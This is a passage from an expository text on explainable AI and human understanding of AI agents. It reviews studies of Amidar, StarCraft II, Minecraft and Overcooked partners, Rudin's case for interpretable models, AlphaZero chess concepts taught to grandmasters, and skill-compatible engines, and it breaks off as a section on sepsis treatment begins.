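Jeff Druce's team at Charles River Analytics, a US research company, experimented on networks that had already been trained. The team started with the Amidar agent described earlier, which had memorised its moves and so played well only until the board changed.

The team then checked whether other training methods would do better. The Amidar agent used DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward from each action and picks the highest. PPO, a common alternative, adjusts the policy directly, and it coped better than DQN with new variants of CoinRun. Druce and colleagues also used CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole, and varied the starting positions far more in the tests than in training. PPO kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%. A third method, MuZero, learns a model of its environment and plans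 with it. It was the best of the three at balancing for up to 50 steps, the furthest ahead the team could practically let it plan, but came second over 500 steps.

The choice of method therefore helps, but all three were prone to the same fault and did worse when the environment differed from the one they had trained in. If a designer cannot remove this brittleness, the next best thing may be to warn people about it. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an Amidar display for this purpose. It plotted two numbers as the game went on. One was the value error,

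value error = Σ |Q(sₜ, a) − V(sₜ)|

where Q is the future reward that the network expects at time t, V is the reward that actually follows, and the sum runs from the present moment to the end of the game. The other was the distance between the current situation and the most similar one in the training data, which the researchers measured in the network's own hidden features. A small error close to the training data may only mean that the agent remembers the situation. A small error far from it suggests that the agent has learned something more general.

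The display also showed what would happen if someone added a line to the board, filled one in or moved the player. The border was green if the agent would still earn over 75% of its usual reward and red if it would not. An operator could not have used the value error live, because calculating it required playing the game to the end.

Eighteen people watched three Amidar agents, some with this display and some without. Acceptance averaged 4.02 out of 5 with the display and 2.67 without it, a significant difference. Trust averaged 3.32 with the display and 2.60 without it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.058), although the paper's abstract reports a significant increase. Participants also predicted from still images how well each agent would do, and those who had seen explanations did only slightly better.

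Participants were asked in the acceptance questions whether the display was useful for understanding the agent, so their preference for the display that explained something is unsurprising. More trust in such a brittle agent would also be a poor outcome, unless people trusted it less when the board changed. The explanations made no clear difference on the prediction task, which came closest to measuring participants' mental models.

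### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Druce's team wanted to explain individual actions with counterfactuals, which describe what the agent would have done if something had been different. A counterfactual for Amidar might be that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would have gone straight if the enemy had not been there. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, people also explain events to themselves by comparing them with things that did not happen.

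The difficulty is representation mismatch, meaning that the network's inputs are low-level game data while people think about things like enemies. The team's solution was CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), a second model that describes the agent in terms people use. Its builders first define variables that can be calculated from the game data, such as a marine's health or the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. They record these variables and the agent's actions over several hundred games, then fit a causal model to them. To explain an action, the software looks for changes to the variables that would have led to a different action. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* gives an example in which the agent would have moved to location A3 if more than two enemies had been in the top half.

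The model has to be causal because variables in a game tend to change together. Suppose an agent retreats whenever its marines are low on health, which is usually when many enemies are near. Records of ordinary play can't show whether the low health or the nearby enemies make it retreat. An experimenter can find out by changing the marines' health and keeping everything else the same.

XAITK reports that the model was over 99% accurate on data kept back for testing. The test covers what the agent did, so it is weaker evidence that the model's counterfactuals are accurate, since these describe what the agent would have done in situations that may never have arisen.

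Even a perfect causal model produces too many explanations. If ten yes-or-no conditions describe a situation, there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of them, and a large share might alter the agent's action. Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from philosophy, in which some flowers died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, and also if the Queen of England had. Both explanations are true, but only the first is sensible, because people know that watering was the gardener's job. Software has no such knowledge unless someone supplies it, and the team found no general way to rank a large change in one condition against small changes in several.

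Designers often deal with this by showing very little. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) explained Pac-Man agents with altered pictures of the game, and showed only one alternative for each situation because the researchers feared overloading people. They also limited the alternative actions to turning around in a corridor or taking a different direction at a junction. This keeps the display simple, but the designer chooses in advance which "what if" question it answers.

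Some evidence supports the fear of overload. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people. One highlighted the parts of the screen the agent was focusing on, and the other used bars to show which types of reward it expected. Their longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that people who received both had a disproportionately high mental load and, in some situations, predicted the agent's next action worse than any other group.

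A summary of the agent's whole behaviour doesn't require choosing a counterfactual each time, but it has to leave out detail. *CausalXRL* (2026) showed participants a graph of which variables influenced which, without the size or direction of the effects. Participants rated the graph higher for helping them understand the agents (4.50) than for containing enough information (3.75). One participant thought it was sensible to leave out the effects' size and direction, because an average effect can mislead when a variable works differently in different situations.

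### A StarCraft II helper with planted faults

The team tested CAMEL in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. The team's first scenario was too complicated because an AI would have needed many tactics to play it well, and participants with no background in AI had only about an hour to learn them.

In the team's custom game, two groups of five marines defend a base against three alien creatures, which appear at the edges of the map with different amounts of health. The participant can control both groups or hand one of them to the AI. Each surviving marine is worth 20 points and the base's supply depot is worth up to 100, so a perfect score is 300. Controlling both groups divides the participant's attention, which makes a competent helper valuable.

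The researchers planted conditions under which the helper failed in about a third of the rounds. For example, it might fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. Its marines then stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy. This rule would be hard to discover by watching, because few players would think to check whether the number of marines was odd. A player who noticed only the enemy's position would see the helper fail on some of those occasions and succeed on others, as workers did with Marvin's hidden features in CAJA.

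Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying CAMEL's explanations. Druce and colleagues report that both mental models and scores improved after the explanations, with no significant improvement before them. Participants became better at using the AI when it would do well and leaving it out when it would not. Some also used their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the AI would not fail. These participants used their knowledge of the error boundary to change the situation as well as to decide whether to rely on the AI.

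The size of these gains is unclear because the paper gives neither the number of participants nor any effect sizes, though it refers to a fuller account elsewhere. *CAMEL*, Charles River Analytics' own summary, says that the results supported all the main hypotheses but also gives no figures.

Practice could also explain some of the gain, because the explanations always came last. The lack of significant improvement in the earlier stages is only weak evidence against this. In the second stage, participants went from playing alone to playing with an unfamiliar partner that failed a third of the time, which may have cancelled out any gain from practice. A second group that spent the same time watching replays without explanations would have shown whether the explanations themselves made the difference. The luring is better evidence that the explanations helped, since general skill at StarCraft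 would not lead anyone to keep enemies out of one particular quarter, though an observant player might have worked this out unaided.

The planted faults also made explanation easier, because each was a short rule about position, health or numbers of units, the same kind of variable that CAMEL uses. An agent like the one in Amidar fails in ways that no short rule describes. The study therefore suggests that explanations can teach people a rule where one exists, but it does not show how often a learned agent's natural failures follow such a rule.

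### What players believed about the helper

Participants had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and had firm expectations. AI opponents in commercial games nearly always behave as players expect, because their designers make sure they do. After a few of the planted failures, several participants decided that the helper was terrible and were reluctant to use it at all, although it did well in two out of three rounds.

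Others understood the explanations but still rejected them, saying they made no sense because no human would fail in that way. Many also described the helper as if it were a person, saying it got overwhelmed or was "scared of the big enemies." One participant saw a player who went for the biggest creature and needed rescuing, when the helper was only attacking the nearest enemy. Hanabi players made a similar mistake when they read intentions into the hints of rule-based agents.

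To overcome these beliefs, the researchers showed participants contrasting examples of good and bad play. They also had them read explanations aloud and say what they meant, several times, before exploring the software on their own. Moody, Druce and Niehaus (2022), in *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming*, therefore include training users' mental models in the system's design. Because participants had a guided lesson as well as the explanations, the results cannot show how well the explanations would have worked without the lesson.

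DARPA's lessons from the whole programme, whose studies involved about 12,700 people, mostly fit this result. Turek's presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* lists them without effect sizes. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make performance worse.

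### Reviewing decisions after the game

StarCraft II moves too fast for anyone to study explanations during play, so Druce's participants saw them in an after-action review. The US Army devised this method in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. The soldiers go over what was supposed to happen and what did happen, discuss why, and agree on what to do differently.

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted the method for one person judging an AI agent. They used another custom StarCraft II game, in which players buy units that then fight on their own. A facilitator stopped the replay after every three decisions and asked the participant what should happen next. The participant watched the next rounds, described what had happened and suggested why. The facilitator then showed them the agent's explanation, and the participant said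 whether they would let the AI make such decisions for them and what they would change. Committing to a prediction first is useful because it reveals errors in people's mental models that they might overlook if they saw the explanation first.

The explanation was a diagram of part of the agent's search. It showed the moves the agent had considered, and the enemy replies and resulting situations it predicted. A person could compare these predictions with the game and find mistakes in the agent's understanding of its world, as some participants in a second study did. This is possible only with an agent that plans ahead using a model of the game. An agent like DQN produces a single number for each action, which gives a person little information about what the agent predicts will happen.

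The first study had eleven students and no comparison group. Nearly all of them found the questions helpful, often because the questions kept their thinking organised, but this does not show how much more accurate their judgements became. The review was also slow, taking participants about 50 minutes for eight stops in a single game. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* defends this kind of effort because people also need training before they work well with new human teammates.

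### A Minecraft partner with its policy on the screen

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations that people could read while they worked. A person and an AI partner worked together to build an 89-piece house in Minecraft as quickly as they could. The partner could gather and craft materials, but only the person could build. They exchanged materials through a chest and could not talk, but the person could see the game from the partner's point of view.

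The partner chose its actions with decision trees, in which the answers to yes-or-no questions lead to an outcome. In a simple tree, the first question might be whether the person is building. If so, the next is whether the chest contains enough stone, and the partner starts on the doors if it does or fetches stone if it doesn't. If the person is not building, a different question leads to another pair of actions. The real trees had the same shape, with two questions leading to each of four outcomes. The partner used one tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its own action based on that inference. The researchers wrote both trees by hand, so the experiment tested a way of displaying a policy but did not include a learned system.

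In the first of two studies, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase giving the partner's current status, and the whole tree with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers stopped the game and asked questions about the three levels of situation awareness. Explanations made no difference to how well people perceived the situation, presumably because the partner's view was already on the screen. Both the phrase and the tree helped people understand what the partner was doing, but only the tree significantly helped them predict what it would do next.

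In the second study, better awareness did not always lead to faster work. Thirty people built the house under all three conditions. They thought they had three different partners, though only the display changed. The researchers classed 17 of them as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with either no explanation or the tree. The tree gave them no measurable benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display included both the tree for inferring their own actions and the tree for choosing the partner's.

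Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already knew well enough what a cooperative partner would do, so reading the display hindered them more than it helped. Participants in the first study only had to watch, so they could give the tree all their attention. This explanation is plausible, but the groups are small, and the researchers divided the participants only after seeing two clusters in their building times. Even the novices had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Confirming the difference between novices and experts would therefore require a larger study that defines the groups beforehand.

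Participants overall rated the partner as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree, even though the partner behaved the same whether or not the tree was shown, and seeing it made nobody measurably faster. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the tree, which was not the best display for either group.

### A partner that people could edit

Another advantage of a readable policy is that people can change it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) shows why they might want to, using an agent from Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked experiments. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a person tried to save time by passing ingredients across the middle counter. The agent had not learned this strategy and stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team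 scored nothing. The person could score 40 by copying the agent's habits, but had no way to tell it about the better plan.

They therefore trained partners whose policies were decision trees. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy in small steps, which is difficult with a tree because a yes-or-no answer cannot change slightly. During training, each question instead produces a number between 0 and 1,

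y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

where x contains the features of the situation, w their weights, b a threshold and α the sharpness of the change from no to yes. To keep the tree readable, the method reduces each question to a single feature and rounds y to yes or no when the agent acts, but uses the smooth version to work out how to improve it. The researchers then removed branches that the agent could never reach. The trees in the two test kitchens ended up with only two and three outcomes.

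Fifty people played four rounds in each kitchen, with ten people in each of these groups:

| Group | Partner's policy | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The participant saw the tree and could change it |
| Retraining | Decision tree | The AI trained for five minutes on the participant's play, and the participant saw the result |
| Visible tree | Decision tree | The participant saw the tree, which stayed the same |
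| Hidden tree | The same decision tree | The participant saw nothing |
| Neural network | Network trained with varied partners | The participant saw nothing |

The comparison between visible and hidden trees best isolates the effect of seeing the tree, because the partner was identical in both conditions. Seeing the tree brought no measurable improvement in either kitchen.

Editing helped in the larger kitchen, where the cooks could work separately or together. The editing group scored higher there than the groups with a fixed tree, and it improved significantly over the four rounds. The retraining group improved too. In the smaller kitchen, where a barrier forced the cooks to pass things to each other, no group improved significantly. Editing seems to suit some operators much better than others. People who already knew about decision trees improved more in the larger kitchen, and ratings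 of the editing software ranged from good to poor.

The neural network's group scored higher than every tree group in the smaller kitchen, and higher than all but the editing group in the larger one. But the network was also a stronger player than the tree. With artificial partners in the larger kitchen, the network scored 295 and the tree 171. The experiment shows that people can score higher with a strong black-box partner than with a weaker readable one, but not what would happen if the two were equally good.

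A high score did not necessarily mean much cooperation either. Two simple hand-written programs scored 306 in the larger kitchen when each cook worked alone, and 408 when they shared ingredients to make more valuable soups. The network's 295 is close to the score for working alone, and none of the human teams came near 408. Paleja and colleagues suspect the network had learned to do everything itself because about a third of its training partners acted at random.

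### The case for interpretable models

The choice between the readable tree and the black-box network is part of a wider debate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

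An explanation can also predict a system's output correctly while relying on different factors from the system itself. COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Other explanations are too vague to be proved wrong. In one example, the explanations for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlighted almost the same parts of a photograph.

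Many researchers accept these drawbacks because they believe that readable models are less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a chart where deep learning scores highest for performance and lowest for explainability, while decision trees score lowest for performance and highest for explainability. They call the chart notional, and Rudin points out that it contains no data. Rudin finds that the difference in accuracy is usually small when the data consist of meaningful features. For example, three short rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs over 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of the forms will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). In a project on New York's electricity grid, methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data, but readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and make much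 better predictions.

Rudin would therefore ban black boxes from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the developer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would exclude nearly all black boxes from such decisions.

The Overcooked results support Rudin's claim that people need not give up performance to get a readable model. The trees scored far below the network, even though they used meaningful features such as what each cook was holding. But the hand-written program that shared ingredients scored 408, which beat the network, so a better readable policy did exist in that kitchen and the training method failed to find it. Knowing this is little help to a developer who has no good way to produce such a policy. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*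 (2026) describes a different method, in which a language model writes one tree to infer what the partner is doing and another to choose an action, then revises both based on the team's score.

Rudin's point about the accuracy of explanations is less useful as a guide to what helps people during a task. Both of Paleja's teams displayed the partner's actual policy, so the explanations could not misrepresent it. Yet seeing the tree did not help people in Overcooked, and explanations slowed experts in Minecraft. CAMEL's explanations were only approximations, but people, who had time to study and someone to teach them, apparently learned from them. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that an exact explanation is of little use to someone too busy to read it. This is less of a problem for the judges and doctors Rudin has in mind.

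In CAMEL, the researchers had planted the faults themselves, so they could check whether the explanations led people to the right answers. Most post hoc explanations can't be checked this way because nobody has a list of an ordinary learned agent's faults, and Rudin's objection applies to them in full.

The argument is strongest for people who have to repair or adapt a system. With a readable policy, Druce's team might have found the Amidar agent's memorised moves much sooner. The participants who edited their partner's tree could correct it directly, which a description of a neural network would not have let them do.

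## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

The Overcooked partners in the last experiment had policies small enough to show on a screen. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, has a policy too large for that. If its moves depend on concepts that people do not have, players must learn those concepts to understand its choices. Researchers have tested whether some of the world's best players can learn them. Chess suits the test because the player and the program see the same board, whereas a doctor may know things about a patient that are missing from a program's data. Strong chess programs can also check whether a move is good.

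### A network and a search

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates how the game will end. The search then explores sequences of moves, starting with moves the network rates as highly probable. It uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions and returns most often to the lines that look best. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) compare this to how a strong player picks a few candidate moves and calculates what would follow each.

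AlphaZero learned only from self-play. Its network learned to predict the results of the games and the moves its search selected. A better network improved the search, which then produced better moves for the network to learn from.

AlphaZero's world model consists of the rules of chess, which programmers supplied, and whatever the network represents about threats or the safety of a king. The rules determine exactly how each move changes the board, so the search needs no probabilities like those in ACAS X. The decision model includes both the network, which suggests and evaluates moves, and the search, which makes the final choice. The division is not clean, because the network also looks ahead a little. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that the network's hidden features indicate whether the opponent could give checkmate on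 the next move.

### Looking for human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched the network for concepts that people use. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to each position. For example, one rule gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while "mobility" scores how freely the pieces can move. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers added 116 of their own.

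To test for a concept, they trained a probe, which is a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from the hidden features in one layer of the network:

predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

The z's are the hidden features. Training a probe sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves AlphaZero unchanged. The researchers fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They kept the formula simple because a more powerful probe could compute the concept itself from the positions of the pieces. They also ran the probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to see what AlphaZero's training had added.

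The probes detected a wide range of human concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. According to the study's preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), probes from about halfway through the network onward could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Many concepts became detectable only after about 32,000 of the one million training steps. After 128,000 steps, the relative piece values in AlphaZero's evaluations were close to those beginners learn.

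Much of the network did not match any human concept on the list. Probes on the later layers usually did no better than those on the middle ones, and sometimes did worse. An automatic method found other patterns in the later layers, but most of them remained unexplained.

AlphaZero's preferred moves also differed between training runs. In reply to a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, two of four runs gave one defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different defence more than 85%. Many experts consider the two defences equally good. These preferences resemble the private conventions of the Hanabi agents, but they do no harm in a competitive game. They could still mislead someone who had learned to predict one version of AlphaZero and then encountered another.

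A successful probe shows that the hidden features contain information about a concept in a form that is simple to read, but not that the network uses the concept. The probe may have detected something else that tends to accompany the concept in real games, or the information may not affect the move. For example, probes could read a Stockfish score called "imbalance" from the early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and the score had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluations.

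As with the StarCraft marines, an experimenter could settle this by changing one concept and nothing else, but the preprint explains that this is often impossible in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once. Altering the hidden features directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that never occurs in play.

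Schut and colleagues pushed the network's hidden features in the direction of known strategic themes, such as placing a rook on an open file. The network could then solve more puzzles on the chosen theme, and the most accurate directions helped the most. This is better evidence than a probe gives that the network uses a concept, though only for themes that people had already named.

### Finding concepts that people lack

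In the published version of that study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices rather than a list of human concepts. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help with a task. They represented each concept as a vector, a list of weights on the hidden features of one layer of the network.

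The researchers first needed positions in which an advanced concept might matter. AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself, and they kept 3,974 positions where the finished network and an earlier version chose different moves. The earlier version was 75 points weaker on chess's Elo rating scale, so the finished one should score about 61% against it. Because the two were this close in strength, the choice of move probably depended on something learned late in training.

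For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search had rated as worse. If z⁺ₜ stands for the hidden features after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a worse one, the method looks for the vector v that

minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

while keeping v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Suppose a network had only three hidden features, with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 in the worse one. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the preferred line 0.9 and the worse one 0.3, separating them with a single feature. Minimising the total weight favours vectors like this. As written, the condition also allows a vector of zeros, so a working version has to require a minimum gap between the two scores. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality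 is reversed.

The method produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to measure how much of the improvement came from seeing good moves of any kind. Students trained on a concept's own positions improved considerably more. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

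The next test was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the hidden features varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. They extracted the main patterns from each set and measured how accurately each could reconstruct a concept vector:

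novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero's patterns

They kept a concept only if this figure was positive no matter how many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

The novelty score depends on which positions occur in human games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could count as novel. Schut and colleagues describe one of their concepts as a new combination of strategies that players already knew separately.

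### The grandmasters' scores

The four participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world championship titles. They received puzzles in which AlphaZero's preferred line fitted one of the concept vectors. The researchers checked AlphaZero's evaluation of each position by having it play the game out. They dropped positions where the predicted result changed along the suggested lines, as well as positions with a known solution. They did not require the best move to be much better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly puzzles with a short, forcing solution.

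Each player worked at home on three or four concepts. They spent two hours solving puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and two hours solving new ones. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it.

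In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to provoke Black into driving it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king, though it looks harmless. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

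| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The paper lists the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15, but the 6-percentage-point gain it reports for that player matches a score of 7 of 16.

All four players improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls, counted in whole puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin, and the calculation treats the 13 results as independent although they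 come from only four players. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

The paper describes no control group. A useful control group would have spent the middle hour studying AlphaZero's moves in random positions, the same comparison the researchers made for their student networks. Without it, we can't rule out that the players learned only that the answers tended to be quiet, surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. That is reasonable, but these players missed three-quarters of the first puzzles, so even a general hint could have helped them. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, chance differences in difficulty could also have affected the scores.

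### Finding the move and grasping the concept

One grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in the first phase and understood the general plan, but missed the queen move that supported it. The answer still counted as correct. In the last phase, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle on the same concept.

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. In one position that seemed drawn, a grandmaster favoured two moves, neither of them AlphaZero's, and the researchers admit that many other moves were viable. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as the quality of a player's moves.

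The researchers could not define the concept precisely themselves, so asking the players to define it would not settle the question. They describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and prevent the opponent's plans, and warn that this may not capture it fully. Their graph of statistical links between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones connects this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the full graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means.

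The study gives fairly good evidence that the players became better at predicting AlphaZero, which is one purpose of a mental model. It gives weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts, and it did not test whether their own play improved.

Experience with Go also suggests that people can learn from a program's moves without being able to explain them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues in which human players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies after superhuman programs appeared. Yet Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says top players have not worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. The remark comes from *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a press article reposted on a computer chess forum, in which a player also describes learning from AI as developing "a gut feeling".

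*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for concepts in a different kind of chess network. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and plays at grandmaster level. However, it struggles at Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. Some of what such a network has learned may therefore apply only to familiar positions, and anyone teaching its concepts to people would need to check for this first.

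### Engines that adapt to people

Some of the grandmasters' disagreements with AlphaZero came from different assumptions about the opponent. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero, playing Black, forced the draw at once. One grandmaster called this "definitely a wrong move" in practice, because Black could have played on without risk and waited for White to make a mistake. AlphaZero had only played against itself, so it evaluates moves as if its opponent were equally strong and rates all drawing moves the same.

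Unlike AlphaZero, the chess engine Maia learns from tens of millions of human games to predict the move that a person of a given strength would play, and it uses no search. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used Maia as a stand-in for a weak human partner. They wanted engines whose moves a weaker player could follow up, because people who copy a strong engine's recommendation often do not know how to continue. They defined a move as interpretable if a weaker partner can find an effective way to continue from it, whether or not anyone can explain the move.

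They tested this in two team games. In the first, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two cannot consult. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with a piece of that type. The weak partner was Maia 1100, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. The opposing team paired another Maia with Leela, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero.

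The researchers built three kinds of strong partner. One was Maia with an added search that looked ahead through moves a person might play. Another was Leela, retrained on games between teams. The third calculated its chance of winning for every combination of who might make the next two moves, and chose the move with the best average. Suppose one move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the strong partner plays next but 30% if the weak one does, and another gives 65% either way. The averages are 55% and 65%, so this engine would choose the second move, although the first is better for a strong player who makes all the team's moves.

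A win counts as 1 and a draw as half in these scores:

| Strong partner | Coin-toss game, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Leela retrained on team games | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% or 4.5% |
| Engine that averages over who moves | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Maia without changes | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

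The retrained engine has two figures for ordinary chess because each team game had its own version of it. All three adapted engines were far weaker than Leela when playing alone but still beat it as partners. Being weak did not help by itself, as the last row shows. Maia with search lost almost every ordinary game against Leela but was the best partner in hand and brain, apparently because its search took account of how its partner and opponents would play.

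Part of the advantage came from exploiting the weak player on the other team. In the coin-toss game, the averaging engine gave up slightly more of its winning chances per move than Leela (1.37 percentage points against 1.16), but the Maia on its team lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team. A version that only set traps for the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its partner scored 57.0%. The 57.0% is a better guide to what such an engine might offer a person without a weak opponent to trap.

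The engines also depended on a good model of their partner. Hamade and colleagues tested the averaging engine with 23 versions of Maia that imitated individual Lichess players, while the engine used only a general model of players at a similar level. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23. When its partner was a weakened Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia 1100 but played in a different style, it scored 44%.

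No people took part in these games. The engines' advantage could shrink with human partners, as it did in Overcooked for the agent trained with a model of human play.

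## Treatment recommendations for sepsis in intensive care

Doctors who treat sepsis cannot check their decisions the way chess engines could check the grandmasters' moves. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In the most severe form, septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low, and over 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Traditionally they give fluids first and add vasopressors if the shock persists. But too much fluid can harm the organs, and doctors disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

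### Why experience does not reveal the errors

Suppose one treatment carries a 40% risk of death and another 35%, and everyone who would survive on the first would also survive on the second. Out of 100 patients, 35 would die and 60 would survive on either treatment. The choice matters for the other five, but nobody can tell which five, because each patient receives only one treatment. A researcher would have to randomly assign about 1,500 patients to each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

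In CAJA, workers saw at once whether Marvin had been wrong. Doctors treating sepsis can't judge a system's advice by whether the patient survives, because patients usually survive even when the advice was bad and often die even when it was good. The outcome also comes days or weeks later, after many other decisions. Blood pressure responds much sooner, but Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warn in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that reaching such short-term goals may have little to do with survival. Doctors therefore cannot learn a system's error boundary by using it.

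### The AI Clinician

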